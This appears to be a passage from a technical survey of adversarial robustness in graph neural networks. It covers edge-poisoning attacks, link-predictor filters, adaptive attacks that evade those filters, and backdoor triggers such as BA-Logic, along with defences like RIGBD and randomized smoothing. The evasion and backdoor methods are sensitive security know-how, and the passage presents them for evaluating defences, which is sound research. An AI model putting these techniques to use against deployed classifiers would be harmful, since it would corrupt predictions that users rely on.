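J(i, j) is the Jaccard similarity of the features of nodes i and j. M weights the routes between two nodes as the Katz index does. Two papers with no words in common can therefore keep their edge if the papers around them are similar. An edge between communities with very different vocabularies will still score low. Talos also deletes a preset number of edges, so it removes as many from a clean graph as from a poisoned one.

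Other safeguards limit what happens to an edge after the link predictor has flagged it. They involve different trade-offs, which are easiest to see at a node with very few edges. Take a class 1 node with the value 0 and one genuine neighbour with the value 1. In an attack, it also gets an inserted neighbour with the value −4. The table shows the node's average under four rules, and the prediction is correct if the average is positive:

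| Rule for flagged edges | Clean graph, only edge flagged | Attacked, only the insertion flagged | Attacked, both edges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reduce their weight to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.43 |
| Delete at most a quarter of a node's edges, rounded down | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Delete them, but keep each node's highest-scoring edge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

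Soft weights keep some of the evidence from a wrongly flagged edge, so they work well when the graph is clean. They can fail when the link predictor flags both a genuine edge and an inserted one, because the inserted edge has a much more extreme value and still dominates the average.

A cap on the share of each node's edges that can be deleted prevents any deletion at low-degree nodes, even of edges an attacker inserted. With a cap of a quarter, a node with three edges or fewer can't lose any. The cap is therefore a poor choice against targeted attacks, which succeed most often at these nodes. It is more suitable when the main concern is losing genuine edges.

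Keeping each node's best edge does better in the example, but if the insertion scores higher than the genuine edge and the predictor flags both, the rule keeps the insertion instead and the average falls to −2. The rule also limits how many edges the defender can delete. In Cora, it would protect between 1,354 and 2,708 of the 5,429 edges, because one edge can be the best for both of its nodes.

Preserving connectivity also protects bridges. The defender goes through the edges from highest to lowest score and protects each one that joins two parts of the graph not yet connected by protected edges. In the eight-node graph, this protects only one edge between the two groups. With the word-based cosine scores from the earlier example, that edge would be the genuine bridge D–E, which scores 2/3, and the defender could delete A–H, which scores 0, without disconnecting the graph.

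This rule would protect 2,484 of the 5,069 edges in the largest connected part of Cora. However, it assumes the graph should be connected. If two groups had no genuine edge between them, the first edge an attacker inserted between them would become their only connection, and the rule would protect it however low its score. Keeping the graph connected also isn't enough for a two-layer GNN, which can't use anything more than two steps away. A more targeted version would block a deletion only if it left a node with no labelled node within two steps, when the node had one before.

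Human review is the most reliable safeguard if someone can compare the edges with an outside record. It makes sense to start with the flagged edges whose deletion would isolate a node or split the graph, since mistakes there do the most damage, and to leave the rest to the other rules.

Manual review also helps a defender avoid cleaning a graph that nobody attacked. If a person checks the 50 lowest-scoring edges and all of them are genuine, there is little reason to delete the next 500 automatically. An attacker may still have added edges that look plausible, but a filter that deletes low-scoring edges wouldn't remove those either.

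## Testing against attacks designed to look plausible

Metattack and Nettack choose edges that harm an ordinary GNN, but they are not designed to evade a link predictor. A filter that catches those edges may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. An attacker who knows how the link predictor scores edges can avoid low-scoring pairs and insert others.

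Avoiding those pairs usually costs the attacker something. In the first section's example, a node with the value 0 has three genuine neighbours with the value 1, and the model predicts the wrong class when the average is negative. Suppose the defender deletes every edge whose two ends differ by more than a fixed limit, and the attacker can insert at most three edges:

| Largest difference the filter allows | Lowest value the attacker can use | Insertions needed |
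|---|---|---|
| No filter | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |

With a limit of 1, the attack needs more edges than the budget allows. The defender can't set the limit lower, because the genuine neighbours also differ from the node by 1. If the genuine neighbours had been more varied, the defender would have had to raise the limit, and the attack would have succeeded. A filter is therefore useful against an informed attacker only if the edges that pass it do much less harm than the edges it removes.

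Papers still commonly report results against fixed attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks* (Ai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes introducing the graph's structure gradually during training. On Cora with a 20% Metattack budget, this raised GCN-Jaccard's accuracy from 75.2% to 81.2%. An attacker who knew about the training method could still use Metattack or switch to a stronger attack, so 81.2% is only an upper limit on accuracy against that attacker.

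### EDoG's adaptive test

In 2022, Xu and colleagues reported an adaptive test of EDoG in which the attacker knows the whole pipeline. The attacker runs it on the clean graph to score every pair of nodes, then inserts edges only from the 25% of pairs that look most benign. The direct attack succeeded 73% of the time on Cora and 84% on Citeseer without this restriction. The restriction reduced success rates by more than half in most combinations of attack and graph. Xu and colleagues conclude that EDoG is difficult to bypass even with full knowledge of it.

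The test doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a success rate measures how much the permitted edges harm the GNN, not how many of them EDoG would flag.

The restriction is also looser than it sounds. Because so few pairs of nodes in Cora are linked, a pair can be in the most plausible quarter and still look less plausible than most genuine edges. The GNN with masking that Dong and colleagues tested, for example, had an AUC of 0.92 for telling edges from unlinked pairs. If its scores are bell-shaped, a random unlinked pair from the most plausible quarter would still look more suspicious than a random genuine edge about 74% of the time.

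A more careful attacker could use only pairs that outscore half of the genuine edges. About 2.3% of unlinked pairs would qualify, which is still some 86,000, or more than 60 for each paper. Most of them probably join papers of the same class and would do little harm. A stricter test would measure how much damage the rest could do.

Another problem is that the attacker uses scores from the clean graph. Xu and colleagues point out that inserting the edges changes the scores, so the chosen edges may still be detected. The change can also help the attacker. In the one-layer example, an inserted edge at a node with three genuine neighbours scored 0.27 on its own, but 0.42 alongside two other insertions. With a threshold of 0.40, an attacker who relied on clean scores would rule out all three edges, even though they would pass if inserted together.

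EDoG's test therefore restricts the attacker's options but doesn't optimise the attack against the whole pipeline. It is reasonable evidence that plausible edges do less harm, but weak evidence about the best attack on EDoG.

### How other graph defences fared

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) tested adaptive attacks much more broadly, with a custom attack for each of seven popular defences. Some of these defences clean the graph, and others change the GNN or its training. All seven were less robust than their original papers had reported, and an undefended graph convolutional network did better than some of them. The custom attacks lowered accuracy much further than the usual ones in both targeted and graph-wide settings, for evasion as well as poisoning.

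Other researchers can reuse the attacked graphs as a first check on a new defence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, did so with about 2,700 graphs and budgets of up to 15%. They scored each model by how far its accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores edges. A score of 0 means no advantage over ignoring the graph, and 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every budget. A graph convolutional network that lost no accuracy at all on Cora would score 0.61. These are some of their results for poisoning on Cora:

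| Model | Attack designed for an undefended GNN | Attack designed for GNNGuard | Attack designed for GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GNNGuard | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Both filters at least double the score against the attack designed for an undefended GNN. Against the attack designed for GNNGuard, neither does better than no defence, and GCN-Jaccard does clearly worse. GCN-Jaccard also scores lower against that attack than against the one designed for GCN-Jaccard itself, so an attack designed for a particular defence isn't necessarily the worst case for that defence.

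Li and colleagues and *GPromptShield* (2026) both attribute such failures to reliance on a fixed property, such as feature similarity, which an attacker can adopt as a constraint. A trained link predictor has the same weakness, even though it uses a mixture of properties that nobody chose by hand. An attacker who has a copy of the predictor can use its score as the constraint without knowing which properties it has learned.

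### A detector trained on simulated attacks

Li and colleagues' own defence, GOOD-AT, uses edges added by a simulated attacker as negative examples, rather than random unlinked pairs. It trains up to 20 detectors, each on a different simulated attack, and removes an edge if any detector flags it. The original edges must be clean, so the method suits evasion attacks but not poisoning.

They tested it on Cora with two adaptive attacks that had full access to the detectors. One used only changes that no detector flagged. The other treated detection as a cost to weigh against damage. The accuracies were:

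| Budget | No defence, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | GOOD-AT, only undetected changes | GOOD-AT, detection as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

In the fourth column, the detectors miss every change, so GOOD-AT behaves like an undefended GNN and the column measures the harm that undetectable changes do. Accuracy on the clean graph was about 85%, so at the 15% budget the attack lowers it by roughly 8 points, compared with 19 for an ordinary attack on an undefended GNN. Li and colleagues call the adaptive attack ineffective against an ordinary GNN, which seems too strong for a loss of 8 points.

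They conjecture, but don't prove, that this trade-off is general: the more damage a change does, the more it differs from the original edges and the easier it is to detect. The experiment is also limited, because the more successful attack ignored the detectors while searching for damaging changes and used the detectors only at the end. An attack that made better use of them could well do more harm.

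Hiding a poisoning attack weakened it less. At a 5% budget on Cora, more than 99% of Metattack's changes touched a training node. A defender can exploit this by training on other nodes, with labels predicted from their features. Li and colleagues spread Metattack's changes evenly over the graph to get around this defence. At a 20% budget, this raised the accuracy of an undefended GNN from 60.3% to 66.8%, which means the attack did about a quarter less damage.

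### Measuring how noticeable an attack is

Researchers often require an attack to be unnoticeable, but they define this differently. Li and colleagues point out that most definitions use properties of the whole graph, such as its degree distribution, its homophily or the share of edges that changed. Nettack can insert four edges and barely change any of these properties, even if each edge looks absurd on its own.

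*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes HideNSeek, a measure of how noticeable an attack is, and compares it with four older measures. A good measure should respond to small attacks, and it should be hard for an attacker to lower it without also doing less damage. To test the second property, the paper compares ordinary attacks with adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the measure. This knowledge tended to help attackers least against HideNSeek. The paper calls HideNSeek "non-bypassable", but the comparison supports only the claim that it is harder to bypass than the other four.

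If a measure like this rates individual edges, a defender can also use it to delete the most noticeable ones. The defender would then need a new adaptive test that includes the deletion step, because an attacker who wants certain edges to survive may choose differently from one who only wants the graph as a whole to look normal.

### Attacks on the link predictor itself

An attacker can also leave a suspicious edge alone and change the edges around it. *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) tests this on SEAL, a GNN that scores a pair of nodes from the small subgraph around them. The attacker knows the trained model and the whole graph, but can't change the pair itself, has to keep the degree distribution almost unchanged, and can make no more changes than the two nodes' combined degree.

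Half of the targets were real links that the attacker wanted SEAL to reject, and half were unlinked pairs that the attacker wanted it to accept. The stronger version of the attack succeeded between 82.5% and 100% of the time on four networks. Changes designed to fool SEAL also fooled simpler scores. The table shows how often each score ranked a real link above an unlinked pair in two of the networks, before and after the attack:

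| Score | US airlines: clean | US airlines: attacked | Political blogs: clean | Political blogs: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 93% | 14% | 91% | 56% |
| Jaccard | 90% | 35% | 86% | 15% |
| Adamic–Adar | 94% | 59% | 91% | 51% |
| Katz | 91% | 78% | 92% | 59% |
| Preferential attachment | 84% | 83% | 90% | 88% |

Preferential attachment barely changed because it uses only node degree. This also makes it a poor choice for finding inserted edges, as the eight-node graph showed.

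Lin and colleagues used only 20 randomly chosen targets per network, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. Masking the edge being scored doesn't help, because the attack doesn't rely on that edge. A newer study, *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026), attacks link predictors through their training data and reports better results than three earlier attacks of that kind.

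These attacks can make real links look implausible so that the defender deletes them, a risk that most tests of edge filters ignore. In the eight-node graph, the genuine edge A–D has a Jaccard score of 2/3 with masking before any attack. If the attacker connects A to F, G and H, that score falls to 1/3, the same as the score of each inserted edge. A defender who deletes every edge scoring 1/3 or less would then remove A–D, which was safe before the attack.

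### New nodes and backdoors

An attacker who can add nodes has more freedom, because they can give a new node any features. For example, someone who opens a fake account also writes its profile, so they can make it closely resemble the profiles of the accounts it connects to. Those edges will then look normal when scored by feature similarity.

The clearest evidence comes from backdoor attacks. The attacker connects a small group of new nodes, called a trigger, to some of the training nodes and labels those training nodes as a chosen class. The GNN learns to associate the trigger with that class, so the attacker can later get the same prediction for another node by connecting a similar trigger to it. The GNN still works normally on nodes without a trigger, so its accuracy on those nodes doesn't reveal the attack.

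Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, compared defences against three such attacks. GTA doesn't try to make its triggers similar to their targets, UGBA does, and DPGBA makes them resemble ordinary nodes in the graph. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded on ogbn-arxiv:

| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
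| Delete edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.01% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| GNNGuard | 0.04% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Delete outlier nodes | 0.01% | 0.01% | 93.3% |
| RIGBD, the paper's own method | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes works against GTA but fails almost completely once the triggers resemble their targets, so testing against GTA alone overstates how well it works. Outlier detection still catches those triggers, but it fails when the attacker also makes them look like ordinary nodes. It flags nodes that a graph autoencoder reconstructs poorly, so it is similar to the reconstruction methods described earlier.

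Removing every trigger from the training data may not be enough to stop an attack. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this, DPGBA still succeeded 35% of the time on Cora, compared with 14% for a random guess among seven classes. Its triggers resemble the neighbours that a node of the target class would normally have, so they can mislead even a GNN trained without them.

### Judging an edge by its effect

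RIGBD ignores whether an edge looks plausible and measures how much predictions depend on it. It works as follows:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Delete each edge with a probability of 50%, and predict every labelled node's class again. Repeat this 20 times with different random deletions.
3. Add up how much each node's predicted probabilities changed.
4. Rank the nodes by this total. The label of the top node is probably the class the attacker wants.
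5. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat the nodes above that point as poisoned.
6. Train a new GNN that learns to be less confident in the attacker's class for those nodes.

The method works because the trigger alone determines the prediction for a poisoned node. An ordinary node usually has several neighbours that support the same class, so losing some of them barely changes its prediction. For this test, RIGBD also leaves a node's own features out of the calculation, so a layer's expected output for an ordinary node stays the same no matter how many edges RIGBD deletes.

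Deleting edges at random also works better than deleting them one at a time. If two edges connect a trigger to its target, removing only one leaves the other, and the prediction barely changes. Random deletion removes both in a quarter of the rounds. The chance that this never happens in 20 rounds is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

On ogbn-arxiv, 90% to 96% of the nodes RIGBD flagged had a trigger, and RIGBD found 85% to 96% of all the poisoned nodes. Clean accuracy was about the same as that of a GNN trained on the clean graph.

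The method suits backdoors better than attacks like Nettack, whose effect may be spread across several inserted edges, with no single edge mattering much. Ordinary low-degree nodes are also harder to rule out as suspicious, because the paper's bound on how much a node's representation is likely to vary is looser for nodes with fewer neighbours.

BA-Logic, a newer attack by Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), also defeats RIGBD. The attacker can't change any labels and doesn't know the design of the target GNN. The attacker can connect triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the desired class, and the triggers have to resemble those nodes. The attack is designed to make the trigger matter more to the GNN's prediction than the node's real neighbours do. On ogbn-arxiv, it succeeded 93.2% of the time against RIGBD, 95.4% against GNNGuard and 96.8% against deleting edges between dissimilar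 nodes.

The unchanged labels can't be the whole explanation, because RIGBD kept the success rates of UGBA and DPGBA below 0.2% under the same restriction. The figures come from BA-Logic's developers, who had little reason to tune RIGBD carefully. They also designed four defences specifically against BA-Logic, but the attack still succeeded between 80% and 92% of the time. RIGBD's near-zero results against the three older attacks were therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a newer one.

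### A minimum test

A defender can't try every possible attack, but a link-prediction defence should at least go through these steps:

1. State what the attacker knows. This includes the link predictor, the threshold, the training data and the final GNN. Test an attacker who knows none of this and one who knows all of it.
2. Start with existing attacked graphs, such as the set from *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. A defence that fails on attacks designed for other methods doesn't need a custom one.
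3. Test attacks whose edges have to pass the filter, at several levels of strictness. Set the levels by comparison with genuine edges, since almost any pair that looks slightly plausible will beat most unlinked pairs.
4. Rerun the whole defence on every attacked graph, as in the four-way test. The strongest attacker should take this retraining into account.
5. Include attacks that change the surroundings of an edge, and count how many genuine edges the defence deletes as a result.
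6. Include new nodes with features that the attacker has chosen. If the attacker could influence the training data, include backdoors as well.
7. Run the same attacks on an undefended GNN and on a model that ignores the edges. Report the lowest accuracy at each budget, along with precision, coverage and the results of the four-way test.

The results also need a check for weak attacks. An attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget can still use any attack available to a weaker attacker, so the best attack found should never do less damage as knowledge or budget increases. If it does, the search failed to find the strongest attack, and the defence probably looks safer than it is.

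### What a certified guarantee would add

Even a thorough test covers only the attacks someone has tried. A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, whatever the attacker knows.

Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the graph, keeps each edge in each copy with probability p, and lets the copies vote on a node's class. If the attacker inserted r edges, a copy contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ʳ. Those copies vote exactly as they would have without the attack. The attacker can influence only the rest, so the winning class would also have won without the attack if:

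lead over every other class > 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If the defender keeps 20% of the edges, the guarantee requires a lead of 20 percentage points in the vote to cover one inserted edge, 59 to cover four, and 89 to cover ten. Few nodes are likely to have a lead of 89 points, so this simple guarantee is more useful against a small targeted attack than against the hundreds of edges that Metattack inserts. It also applies only to inserted edges, and it doesn't establish that the original prediction was correct.

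Thinning the graph this much can also lower accuracy. In a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a version of randomized smoothing reduced GTA's success rate on Cora from 99% to 53%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 73%.

The proof of the guarantee no longer holds if the defender filters the full graph with a link predictor before making the thinned copies. The inserted edges can affect which genuine edges survive the filter, so even copies that contain no inserted edges may vote differently. Under poisoning, the defender therefore has to train the link predictor, choose the threshold and train the GNN separately on each thinned copy. Estimating a vote share to within about 3 percentage points takes around 1,000 copies.
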